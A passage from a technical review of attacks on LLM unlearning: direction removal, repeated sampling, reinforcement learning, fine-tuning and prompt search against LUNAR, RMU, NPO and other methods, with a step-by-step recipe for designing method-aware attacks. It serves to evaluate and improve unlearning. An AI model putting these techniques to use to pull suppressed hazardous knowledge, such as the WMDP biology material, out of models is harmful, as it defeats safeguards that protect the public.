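A second version of the attack used neither the original weights nor any information about which layer LUNAR had changed:

1. Collect forget-set prompts that the model refuses and other prompts that it answers.
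2. At each of the 32 layers, subtract the average activation on answered prompts from the average on refused ones.
3. Choose the layer where this difference is longest.
4. Remove the direction of the difference from that layer's output.

Layer 22, which the red-teamer had edited, stood out by a wide margin. The estimated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the one computed from the weights. LUNAR's large, concentrated change protects it from rounding but also makes the edited layer easy to find.

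This version recovered 45% of the answers and worked best at a strength of 0.5. Stronger removal produced garbage, and weaker removal produced fluent but wrong answers. It is not clear why two such similar directions gave 45% and 100%. A cosine of 0.988 still means an angle of about nine degrees, so removing the estimated direction completely would leave about 15% of the disturbance, which may be enough to spoil a precise answer. The attack was also not fully blind, since finding the best strength meant comparing replies with the correct answers. An attacker without them could discard the strengths that produced garbage but would struggle to tell a fluent wrong answer from a right one.

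### Asking again

Before any attack, the LUNAR model answered about 5% of the forgotten questions correctly on the first try. When the red-teamer sampled 16 replies to each question, about 30% of the questions got at least one correct reply.

Researchers often test unlearned models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Deployed models usually sample from the probabilities, so they can produce replies that greedy decoding never does. In a logit-lens test by Shen and colleagues, the final layer of the unlearned Llama assigned a probability of only 16% to "I", the usual first word of its refusals. The next most probable token had less than 2%, so greedy decoding would always start with "I", but sampling from the full distribution would start with a different token about five times out of six.

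Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned repeated sampling into a measure of unlearning. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and they average over the questions, estimating each from 200 sampled replies. They also explain why a single lucky token can matter so much. Once the model has produced the first token of a forgotten answer, it often continues with high confidence. Their results for a small Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, include a model that never saw the forgotten ones:

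| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Never saw the authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

In the last row, a model with nothing to recover gained 28 points between one try and 16, slightly more than the 25 points that the LUNAR model gained on PISTOL. Scores can therefore rise with more tries even when no knowledge is recovered. The two benchmarks score answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but some of LUNAR's 30% could come from guessing.

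The correct answers must have come mostly from a minority of questions. If every question had a 5% chance of a correct answer on each try, 16 tries would have produced one for about 56% of the questions, not 30%. The redirection may have been weaker on that minority, or the answers may have been easier to guess. A developer can get a result like this with little effort, and it indicates that the refusals are incomplete and that an attacker has a starting point.

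### Rewarding the answers that slip through

Reinforcement learning can make rare correct answers common. The red-teamer used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model produces several replies to the same prompt and training favours the better ones. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, give the formula for how strongly training pushes each reply:

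advantage = (reply's reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

Suppose one reply in a group of 16 is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the correct reply has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one has about −0.26. Training then makes the correct reply much more probable. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Zhao and colleagues had this problem when they used GRPO for the opposite purpose, to stop models from revealing well-known algorithms. Almost no reply earned a reward at first, so they had to teach the model some refusals by ordinary fine-tuning before GRPO could work. The red-teamer didn't need this extra step because the LUNAR model already revealed some of the information it was meant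 to have unlearned.

A reply was rewarded if enough of its words matched the correct answer. After five passes through the data, first-try recovery rose from 5% to 60%. Training mainly changed the layers before the edited one and did not reverse the edit. The red-teamer thinks the model learned to reach its answers without triggering the redirection.

In the small example, that would mean changing the earlier layers so that the question about Germany arrives as (2, 2) instead of (2, 1). The rank-one matrix would remain but add nothing. Measuring q·x on the forgotten questions before and after training would test this. Without that measurement, the location of the changes is weak evidence, because about two-thirds of the layers come before layer 22 and the edit occupies only one matrix.

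The recovered answers are also weaker evidence of stored knowledge than those from direction removal. Each reward tells the model whether its guess was right, so for a question with two possible answers, one or two rewards are enough to teach the answer to a model that never knew it. That can't explain the recovery of an address such as "941 Tncnje Way", which no model would guess by chance, but the overall figure of 60% combines both kinds of question. That figure is higher than the 30% reached with 16 tries. Extra samples during training could account for some of the difference, and learning to avoid the redirection on a few questions may also have helped on the rest.

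*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) provides some precedent for this use of reinforcement learning. It describes models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Reinforcement learning often recovered these abilities without the password as long as someone could judge the answers, though less reliably than fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations.

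### What the first round of tests missed

Shen and colleagues designed attacks around their own method, as critics of unlearning research ask. But they based their main attacks on the method's description, skipping the layers it edits and subtracting the vector it is supposed to add. The red-teamer instead worked from what training had actually done to the weights and activations. Shen and colleagues' attacks were also fixed interventions, which did not let the model adapt. An edit to one matrix may withstand a fixed intervention but fail once an optimiser can adjust all the layers around it.

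However, the developers attacked a version with three edited layers, while the red-teamer attacked one with a single edited layer, at layer 22 instead of their preferred layer 19. The red-teamer acknowledges that stacking redirections across layers might make the attacks much harder. Results on RMU give some reason to doubt this, since Łucki and colleagues recovered everything from a model with three altered layers by removing one direction at each. Nobody has reported the same test on LUNAR.

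Another limit is that the contracts are synthetic. The red-teamer suggests that real knowledge may be harder to recover because it is spread more widely through the weights. That could well be true of the reinforcement-learning attack, but for LUNAR, wider storage suggests easier recovery. LUNAR changes only one matrix, so the more widely a fact is stored, the less of it the edit can have removed.

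The reinforcement-learning attack also requires a way to check answers, which the red-teamer concedes may be hard to find. An auditor can check every answer against the forget set, but an outsider trying to learn the forgotten facts can usually check only answers that can be tested directly, such as a password or a piece of code. Direction removal requires much less, since the attacker only has to see which questions the model refuses.

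## How much knowing the method adds to an attack

How much an attacker gains from knowing the unlearning method depends on which general-purpose attack is used for comparison. An attacker who knows how RMU or LUNAR works can look for the right direction to delete, but could also fine-tune the model on whatever text is at hand, and it isn't obvious that this would work any worse. When Łucki and colleagues attacked Zephyr models, paraphrased questions and other simple prompts recovered almost nothing from the RMU version, while deleting a direction restored its full score on WMDP-Bio. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set closed 92% of the gap to that score.

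### Why general-purpose attacks can miss

General-purpose attacks can fail on an unlearned model for at least three reasons that don't require the knowledge to be gone.

GCG fails on RMU because the noise RMU introduces hides the effect of any token swap, which leaves GCG without a usable gradient. It became useful only when Łucki and colleagues changed the search to minimise that noise.

Other attacks can fail because they are designed to get around refusals, and not every unlearned model refuses. Most jailbreaks work this way, and so does deleting the refusal direction, the single vector that governs refusals in many chat models. Deleting a similar direction worked against LUNAR because LUNAR produces refusals. An RMU model typically responds to questions about the forgotten subject with gibberish, and removing its ability to refuse doesn't change that.

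An attack can also be aimed at the right target but applied to the wrong part of the model. Deleting a direction at a single layer recovered most of the gap on the RMU version of Zephyr but much less on the NPO and DPO versions, where the suppression is spread across many layers. A shortcut for finding the direction is to take the one along which activations vary most. Deleting that direction had worked on RMU with the chat format, but on the NPO and DPO versions it hardly changed the biology score and lowered the MMLU score by about ten points, so an evaluator who stopped there would have recorded both models as robust.

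When an attack recovers little, it can be hard to tell whether the attack was unsuited to the unlearning method or the model no longer contains the information. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) describes an attack called ReGap, which recovers information that a model has become less likely to reveal after ordinary further training on other data. ReGap added almost nothing to recovery from two versions of GPT-2 Medium unlearned with NPO, and recovery from the more strongly unlearned version stayed at 32.0%. The paper treats this as a test of the attack's limits, since NPO makes information inaccessible in a different way. But NPO may also have removed some of the information. An attack built for NPO would help decide between these explanations.

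### Six unlearned versions of one model

A 2026 study compared attacks with different targets on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their developers had unlearned on WMDP-Bio. The methods were RMU, NPO, gradient difference (GradDiff), IDK-AP (which trains the model to say it doesn't know), and variants of RMU and NPO that use ILU, a technique meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2%.

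The study began with the refusal direction. Deleting it is a meaningful test only if the model then stops refusing, so the study tested each model on harmful requests that weren't used to find the direction. Only the ILU-RMU model gave a clean result. Deletion cut its refusal rate from 98% to 0% but didn't raise its WMDP-Bio score, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 percentage points. Deleting random directions, or a control direction computed in the same way, also had no effect on the score.

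The other five models couldn't provide a proper test:

- In the RMU model, deletion reduced refusals only partly.
- The IDK-AP model complied with most harmful requests before the attack, so there was no refusal behaviour to remove. The original Llama had refused 98% of them.
- The GradDiff model refused less often after deletion, but its text was too degenerate to interpret.
- The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote such incoherent text that counting their refusals was meaningless.

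A flat biology score from any of these five would have been poor evidence of forgetting.

The author then deleted the forget-set direction, computed as Arditi and Chughtai had done against RMU. In a separate attack, the author fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, with the share of the gap in brackets, and how fine-tuning changed MMLU scores. The starting scores come from the fine-tuning experiment and differ by at most 0.3 points from those in the deletion experiment.

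| Model | No attack | Forget-set direction removed | Fine-tuned on mathematics | MMLU before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% (57%) | 69.5% (92%) | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.9% (61%) | 57.8% (61%) | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% (64%) | 49.3% (48%) | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 42.1% (19%) | 40.4% (14%) | 47.3%, 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | none confirmed | 54.1% (59%) | 24.9%, 54.7% |
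| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | none confirmed | 44.3% (37%) | 54.7%, 57.1% |

The ILU-RMU row is the best evidence that it matters which direction is deleted. Deleting the refusal direction from this model recovered nothing, while deleting the forget-set direction in the same way recovered 61% of the gap. Random and matched control directions again produced no significant recovery, and MMLU scores stayed about the same.

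On the RMU model, however, the mathematics problems did much better than the attack designed for RMU. That may be partly because the attack followed Arditi and Chughtai's early version of direction removal. Giving each layer its own direction had worked much better on Zephyr and might have helped here.

ILU offered some protection against fine-tuning, which recovered 61% of the gap with ILU and 92% without it. It offered none against direction removal, which recovered 61% with ILU and 57% without it. A developer who tested ILU-RMU only by fine-tuning would have seen a real improvement but missed that direction removal, an older attack, still worked just as well.

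The NPO results are harder to interpret. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the input, so the author hesitated to call its higher score recovery. But random directions didn't raise the score, so the increase still needs an explanation. Perhaps the attacked model could pick the right letter without being able to write a sensible sentence about it. The author tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method on each of the four models not based on RMU. Choosing the best of 16 could add two or three points by luck. That is small compared with NPO's 30-point rise, but a substantial part of IDK-AP's seven-point rise.

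Fine-tuning raised GradDiff's MMLU score from chance level to 54.7%, so its biology gain could simply reflect a general repair of the model. The author attributed NPO-ILU's gain to a shift in which letter the model favoured, because the model's text was still incoherent. That explanation seems too weak, because a model that only changed its favourite letter would still score about 25%. NPO-ILU's score of 44.3% suggests that some knowledge affected its choices.

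The paper also examines a sample of the explanations that the RMU and ILU-RMU models gave when they wrote out their answers. Among answers that changed after direction removal, 40% of RMU's and 47% of ILU-RMU's had reasoning that supported the correct choice. In another 37% and 43%, respectively, the reasoning contradicted the choice or made no sense. In the remaining cases, the model picked the correct letter but its text didn't support it.

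The reasoning was also often unsound on questions that the same models answered correctly both before and after the attack. It was sound in only 63% of these cases for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU, and contradictory in 37% and 30%, compared with about 7% contradictory in the original Llama. Much of the confusion therefore came from the unlearned models rather than the attack. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 30 answers each, which is too few to be sure that 40% and 63% really differ. A smaller, unblinded reading of answers after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Still, the attacks seem to have recovered less usable knowledge than the multiple-choice scores imply.

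### Fine-tuning without a theory of the method

The strongest case against tailoring attacks comes from Łucki and colleagues' own experiments. The table compares their results on Zephyr for fine-tuning and direction removal, again with the share of the gap in brackets.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
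| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Direction removal at every layer | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |

Direction removal was the stronger attack only against RMU, the method whose changes to the model it matches best. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples also lowered MMLU by less than two points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 fully restored the hazardous knowledge for all three methods. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised the NPO model's score to 40.0%, close to the original model's 42.6%. Removing directions at every layer had wrecked the NPO model.

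The procedure took little compute. Łucki and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, and made three passes through the examples, updating after each example, so ten examples meant 30 updates. The retain set covers general biology and excludes the forgotten material by design, so 30 updates on it are unlikely to have taught the model the answers to the WMDP questions.

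Even this attack involved a little adaptation. Łucki and colleagues used plain text as the examples for RMU, but turned the texts into multiple-choice questions for NPO and DPO, whose unlearning had used such questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests why the form of the examples might matter. It finds that similar syntax matters more for this kind of recovery than shared topic, which earlier work had mostly used to explain it. In an unlearned model, text that is syntactically similar to the forgotten text produces similar activations, and training on it changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text would.

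This could explain an earlier result by Deeb and Roger, who undid the unlearning of business questions from MMLU by fine-tuning on other subjects such as chemistry. It may also help explain why school mathematics, which comes as questions with answers, worked so well on the Llama models. Not all training data works, since Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on unrelated Wikipedia text without success.

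An attacker can also choose retraining data related to the forgotten subject. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, assumed an attacker who has neither the original model nor the full forget set but can fine-tune the unlearned model, perhaps through a company's online interface. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, applied unlearning to remove it, and then retrained the model on part of that material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After retraining, it answered "Hermione Granger".

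This attack uses knowledge of the subject instead of the method. Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on paragraphs of general knowledge drawn from public articles, and found that gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and two other methods were vulnerable. The attack recovered the missing keywords more than 70% of the time when unlearning was shallow, but less often as unlearning went further. More retraining didn't always help, and with gradient ascent on TOFU, success fell after about 40 steps.

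### Searching for prompts

A general attack that worked through prompts alone would further weaken the case for tailoring attacks to the unlearning method. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* tested this on a small Llama model that had learned all of TOFU's invented authors and then unlearned two of them. A second language model generated prompts in eight styles and rewrote those that failed. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, with two other methods in between. The model's success rate before unlearning was 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had achieved very little.

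But the figures depend on a lenient count. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. A human annotator checked ten replies and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. In one of the disagreements, the unlearned model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored the reply 0.739. Another reply, from the RMU model, described a novelist as an expert on C# programming and counted as a success with a score of 0.213. A correct answer that scored 0.190 was not counted. Without a success rate for a model never trained on the authors, it's impossible to say how much of the 84.3% is recovered knowledge.

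A stricter count gives very different results. The August study borrowed its search strategy from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), in which even a reply scored at around 0.8 didn't count as a leak. On TOFU, *REBEL* raised the success rate from 0.25% to 16.5% for RMU and from 4.75% to 36.25% for NPO. Its models were smaller and had unlearned 20 authors instead of two, so the results aren't directly comparable with the August study's, but the different standards probably account for much of the difference.

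The search resembles selective breeding. A language model writes 1,500 variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and the 20 variants with the highest leakage scores become the parents of the next round. Over five rounds the attacker can try 4,220 prompts for one question. Rybak and colleagues also ran this on 100 WMDP-Bio questions, using unlearned Llama-3-8B models from the group that had supplied five of the six models above:

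| Model | No attack | 1,000 sampled answers | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" training | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff | 21% | 24% | 31% |

The "I don't know" model appears to be the same IDK-AP model that reached only 42.1% after direction removal and 40.4% after training on mathematics. Prompt search looks far stronger at 93%, but the search favours prompts that raise the probability of the correct letter, and the model that writes them is shown the correct answer, so the figure isn't an ordinary accuracy. With four options and thousands of attempts, the search could succeed on a model that had no knowledge of the subject, if its choice of letter changed easily with the wording. GradDiff's low figure might then only mean that the model nearly always outputs the same letter. Running the same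 search towards a randomly chosen wrong answer would show how large this effect is.

Scoring the prompts requires the answers, so an outsider trying to learn them couldn't run this search, and it is more useful to an auditor.

The results also give a reason not to rely on a single general-purpose attack. When Rybak and colleagues retrained models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO on some of the forgotten data, the models regained their biology scores at similar speeds, but the prompt search succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU, it succeeded more often for SimNPO (60%) than for NPO (36.25%).

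### Where prompts fail without the method

The published RMU version of Zephyr allows a closer comparison, because different groups attacked it with text alone. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) rewrote the WMDP-Bio questions as dialogues and poems, removed the technical terms or replaced them with variables, translated the questions into about a dozen languages, and put filler text before them. The model scored 30.7% on the original questions and between 26.2% and 34.2% on the modified ones. The changes also did little to raise the score of an RMU version of Llama-3-8B, which started at 27.7% and never exceeded 28.3%.

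The same prompts had a large effect on a Zephyr model unlearned with a different method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Putting a few paragraphs of meaningless Hindi in front of each question raised the model's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%. Jang and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression. The attack used no knowledge of ELM, and an attacker who tries enough such tricks will sometimes find one that works.

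Jang and colleagues concluded that ELM had only suppressed the knowledge, while RMU had removed it robustly. The conclusion about removal is wrong for this RMU model, because Łucki and colleagues had recovered much of the knowledge from the same published model with their optimised prefix and edited spellings, which also change only the input. They succeeded because, unlike Jang and colleagues, they knew which disturbance they had to prevent.

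Rewriting probably did so little because a single remaining trigger word is enough to start the noise. Jang and colleagues removed technical terms from the questions, but their instructions to the rewriting model covered only the question, so the answer options probably still contained trigger words. Their measurements fit this explanation. Only 37% of the RMU model's replies to the unmodified questions were valid letters, and those were correct 39% of the time. On the other questions, the most probable of the four letters was correct about 25% of the time, the same as guessing, so the noise may have affected only part of the test.

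The comparison is imperfect because Łucki and colleagues needed the model's weights to find their prefix and their edits, while Jang and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only outputs and logits. An attacker who knew only how RMU works would have known to look for trigger words, but not which words they were. But once someone has found the edits on an open model, others can use them on similar models without the weights.

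### What knowing the method buys

One advantage of a tailored attack is that it can work without changing the model's weights. This matters to a customer who can send prompts but can't fine-tune the model. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because a model whose weights haven't changed can't have learned the answers during the attack. After a fine-tuning attack, someone has to show that the training data didn't teach or restore any relevant knowledge. That is fairly easy if the data is school mathematics, but not if it is part of the forget set.

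A tailored attack can also need less data, although the saving is small when an alternative attack needs only ten paragraphs of general biology. Direction removal needs prompts but no correct answers, and Dang and colleagues recovered biology knowledge using only cybersecurity questions. The enhanced GCG prefix needed six questions. By comparison, Łucki and colleagues report that fine-tuning achieved full recovery for all three methods only with 1,000 retain-set examples.

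The larger gain from knowing the method is an explanation of what blocks the model's knowledge, which a developer needs in order to fix the method. Fine-tuning the RMU version of Llama to 69.5% is good evidence that most of the biology knowledge was still there, but it doesn't show what had been blocking it. Direction removal on Zephyr located the block in layers 5 to 7, and the paired tests on ILU-RMU distinguished it from the model's refusals.

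In Zephyr unlearned with NPO, fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples closed more of the gap than direction removal or the enhanced GCG prefix did. Fine-tuning therefore reaches knowledge that the more targeted attacks miss, which suggests that nobody yet understands NPO's suppression well enough to design an attack around it.

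## What designing a method-aware attack requires

Designing an attack around a particular defence is an older problem than unlearning. Researchers first worked on it with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. The attacker changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it, usually by following the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the result. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partially.

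One of the seven defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten marks, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. Small changes in brightness therefore usually have no effect, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The developers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the thermometer code when running the classifier but computed the gradient from a smooth approximation of it, and accuracy fell to 0%.

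GCG failed on RMU for much the same reason. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a masked gradient, one of which is that attacks that don't use gradients do better than attacks that do. RMU shows this sign, since ordinary GCG recovered nothing from it, while spelling edits chosen by reading activations were very effective. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to the common practice of treating the five signs as a sufficient test, so their absence doesn't rule out a masked gradient.

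### Why developers' own attacks fell short

By 2020, the developers of nearly all new image defences tested them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences and defeated them all using only well-known techniques. They found that developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. They argue that someone can build a weak defence to stop any given attack, so surviving old attacks is only a sanity check.

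Representational Ablation, an unlearning method that pushes activations both ways along one direction, partly resisted direction removal, but fine-tuning on five forget-set texts reversed the unlearning.

Tramèr and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest attack that could work, because its failures are easier to diagnose. They insist that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automates part of the design by combining and tuning components of existing attacks. On 10 of 24 defended models, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more successful image changes than the leading automated test, and it did at least about as well on the others. But people designed those components, so the result doesn't show that a program could discover a new kind of weakness.

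*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extends the approach to language models, with adaptive attacks on defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Unlearning researchers have been slower to adopt this approach. Rybak and colleagues complain that evaluations are often still non-adaptive and so can wrongly count refusal under standard prompts as forgetting.

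### Looking for knowledge instead of a wrong label

An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed against a classifier, for example by replacing a cat with a dog. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat the failure of an unlimited attack as evidence that the attack is faulty. Unlearning has no equivalent check. An attack may fail because the knowledge is really gone, and an unlimited attack may succeed only because it trained the model on the forget set and taught it the answers again. An attack meant to find stored knowledge therefore has to limit how much information about the subject it supplies, much as image attacks limit how much the pixels can change.

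An attack on unlearning also has a narrower goal than an attack on an image classifier, because it must recover the right answer rather than produce any wrong label. Searching for a prompt that makes the right answer more probable is risky, because the search may find a prompt that contains or hints at the answer. An indirect objective, such as matching activations, avoids some of this risk. Against several image defences, Tramèr and colleagues changed a picture until its activations at an inner layer matched those of a different picture. Łucki and colleagues' enhanced GCG similarly brings an unlearned model's activations closer to the original model's.

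### From the loss to an attack

Tramèr and colleagues began each attack by reading the defence's paper and code for possible weaknesses, then tested their hypotheses and revised the attack as they learned more. Applied to unlearning, this process has five steps:

1. Work out how a model could satisfy the unlearning loss and still keep the knowledge.
2. Find the layers and tokens where this happens.
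3. Choose the smallest intervention that would undo it.
4. Choose an objective that improves only as the suppression weakens.
5. Tune the details on a few questions and test the attack on others.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the invented authors in TOFU, then uses a loss like RMU's to make it forget one of them, Evelyn Desmet. The questions about the other authors are the retain set.

This loss doesn't constrain the later layers directly, so they may still be able to produce the answers. The retain set contains many questions worded like "Where was Evelyn Desmet born?", so the model has to distinguish the two sets mainly by the name. A reasonable hypothesis is that the altered layers respond to the name by adding a large vector and leave the rest of the activation in place. Alternatively, the vector may replace the activation, in which case removing it wouldn't help.

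To test these hypotheses, the attacker runs the same questions through the original and unlearned models and compares their activations. The activations should match on "Where was" and start to differ at the name. The affected layers depend on the method. RMU disturbs Zephyr's activations by layer 7 of 32. In the models studied in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. The paper interprets this as evidence that the knowledge is largely intact. Similar activations alone can't establish that, but they suggest that an attacker should start with the later layers.

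An attacker without the original model could compare questions about Desmet with the same questions about other authors. The shared wording would cancel out, but the difference would include whatever identifies Desmet as well as the noise. Deleting that difference might stop the model from looking up the right person. This should be less of a problem with WMDP, because its questions cover many topics and the average isn't tied to one name.

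The smallest intervention is to delete one direction after the altered layer. If that recovers only some of the answers, the attacker can also delete the direction at the layers just before the altered one, as was necessary with RMU on Zephyr. If the activations return to their normal length but the model still can't distinguish one question about Desmet from another, the rival hypothesis becomes more likely.

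If the attack involves a search, its success depends heavily on the choice of objective. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They describe a defence that has a separate detector for each label. Its developers had designed an attack to raise the highest score among the detectors for wrong labels, but the attack could raise every detector's score equally, which wouldn't change the label. When Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label at a time, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

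Fluent text is an unreliable objective for attacking an RMU model, though it is appealing because the model otherwise produces gibberish. Łucki and colleagues took 24 prefixes that they had optimised against RMU and used the original model to score how plausible each one's output was. Up to about 40% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, prefixes that produced more plausible text also tended to recover more knowledge. Above that, the relationship broke down, and the prefixes that produced the most plausible text varied widely in accuracy. Coherent answers were relatively easy to get but often wrong. Desmet considers matching the original model's activations a better objective, provided that the attacker tests the result on questions that the search didn't use.

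TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so the attacker could tune the attack on five and test it on the other fifteen. Tuning can take a lot of work. For enhanced GCG, Łucki and colleagues used prefixes of at least 100 tokens, and repeatedly optimised a prefix on an easier prompt before using it as the starting point for a harder one.

### What each attack needs

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reviews attacks that exploit the unlearning process and concludes that they need either preparation before unlearning, such as poisoned training data, or a comparison between the original and unlearned models. Many recovery attacks need neither. The table follows a list by Łucki and colleagues, except for the row on spelling edits, which is inferred from their algorithm.

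| Attack | Original model | Forget-set data | Access needed to run it | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Not needed | Not needed | Read activations | – |
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Helps | Change weights | Retain-set text for forget-set data |
| Weight deletion | Not needed | Helps | Change weights | – |
| Direction removal | Helps | Helps | Edit activations | Activations on harmless text for the original model; prompts the model won't answer for forget-set data |
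| Enhanced GCG | Needed | Not needed | Write prompts | A fine-tuned copy for the original model; prompts the model won't answer for forget-set data |
| Spelling edits | Helps | Helps | Write prompts | The same as for direction removal |

The access column lists only the access needed to run each attack. To find the prompts for the last two attacks, an attacker also needs the weights of an unlearned model.

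An attacker who has already undone the unlearning in a fine-tuned copy of the model still has a reason to use that copy if they want a prompt that will work on someone else's.

### Outliers and chat formatting

Even an attack based on the right hypothesis can fail because of details that have little to do with unlearning. Direction removal depends on an average, and a few extreme activations can distort it. Suppose the attacker collects 100 activations from forget-set questions. In 99 of them, RMU has added 10 units of noise along the third axis. The other comes from the start-of-text token and is 1,000 units long along the first axis. If the comparison text contributes no such token and its activations average zero, the estimated direction is that of

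(10, 0, 9.9)

which is about 45 degrees away from the noise. Deleting it would leave about 70% of the noise in place. To filter out such tokens in Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues measured distances among the first 1,000 activations they had collected and discarded every token more than three standard deviations from the average.

Chat formatting, the special tokens that mark who is speaking, also had a large effect on scores. An early DPO version of Zephyr, which Łucki and colleagues trained only on chat-formatted questions, scored 28.7% on WMDP-Bio with the format and 46.8% without it. Another, trained only without the format, scored 45.9% without it and 61.7% with it, close to the original model's 63.5%. An attacker could have undone much of the unlearning just by adding or leaving out the formatting. For their final DPO and NPO models, Łucki and colleagues applied the format to a random half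 of the training examples.

The attacks were also sensitive to formatting, and accuracy with the same GCG prefix could differ by 20 points depending on the format. Testing in only one format can also hide damage to the model. After Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the cybersecurity version of the DPO model on five forget-set examples, it scored 54.1% on MMLU without the chat format but only 37.2% with it. They suggest that language models are good at behaving differently in different settings. An attacker should therefore try both formats before concluding that an attack has failed, and check both for damage if it succeeds.

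### Working out the method and the target

An attacker who doesn't know which unlearning method the developer used can start by looking for clues in the model's replies. Text that turns to gibberish after a particular word suggests RMU, while a fluent refusal suggests DPO or LUNAR. These clues are not decisive, since some models unlearned with NPO or gradient difference also produce incoherent text.

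An attacker can find better clues in the model's activations. Łucki and colleagues plotted the RMU model's activations for hazardous questions and for Wikipedia text along the two directions of greatest variation, and found that a straight line could separate the two groups almost perfectly. Some separation would probably appear in any model, because the texts differ in topic and format. Harmless questions in the same format would make a better comparison. The red-teamer who attacked LUNAR found its edited layer by comparing refused prompts with answered ones.

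The attacker may also have to find out what the model has forgotten. The search by Au and colleagues, which looks for questions that draw unusual refusals, worked somewhat differently on the three unlearning methods they tested:

| Method | Forgotten questions that the search reconstructed | Reconstructed questions that were really forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96.6% | 58.6% |
| NPO | 94.3% | 53.0% |
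| LUNAR | 78.0% | 79.9% |

Au and colleagues explain that DPO and NPO spread refusals widely, so the search finds nearly all the forgotten questions but also many that the developer never targeted. LUNAR's refusals are more specific, so a reconstructed question is more likely to be correct. But the results for LUNAR vary a lot. On TOFU, the search reconstructed 66.7% of the forgotten questions on average, with a standard deviation of 36 points.

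Unintended refusals can mislead even an exhaustive search. The PISTOL contracts allow 18,216 combinations of company pair and question template, and trying them all identified the forgotten pair in only 88.9% of runs, because the model also refused questions about related pairs. With 1,000 queries, the adaptive search succeeded every time by returning to the most suspicious candidates. When NPO was used for unlearning on PISTOL, the search reconstructed 96.1% of the questions, even though the model's replies had no words in common with the forgotten answers.

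An attacker could use the reconstructed questions in place of the forget set, since direction removal and enhanced GCG only need prompts that the model won't answer. Even a question that the developer never targeted might be useful if the model refuses it for the same reason. But the search works only if the forgotten names also appear in the retained questions. Estimating how many names the developer removed is harder than finding them. In one test with two forgotten TOFU authors, the search ranked both above all the others in every run but got the number right in only four of nine runs.

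### Diagnosing suppression from activations

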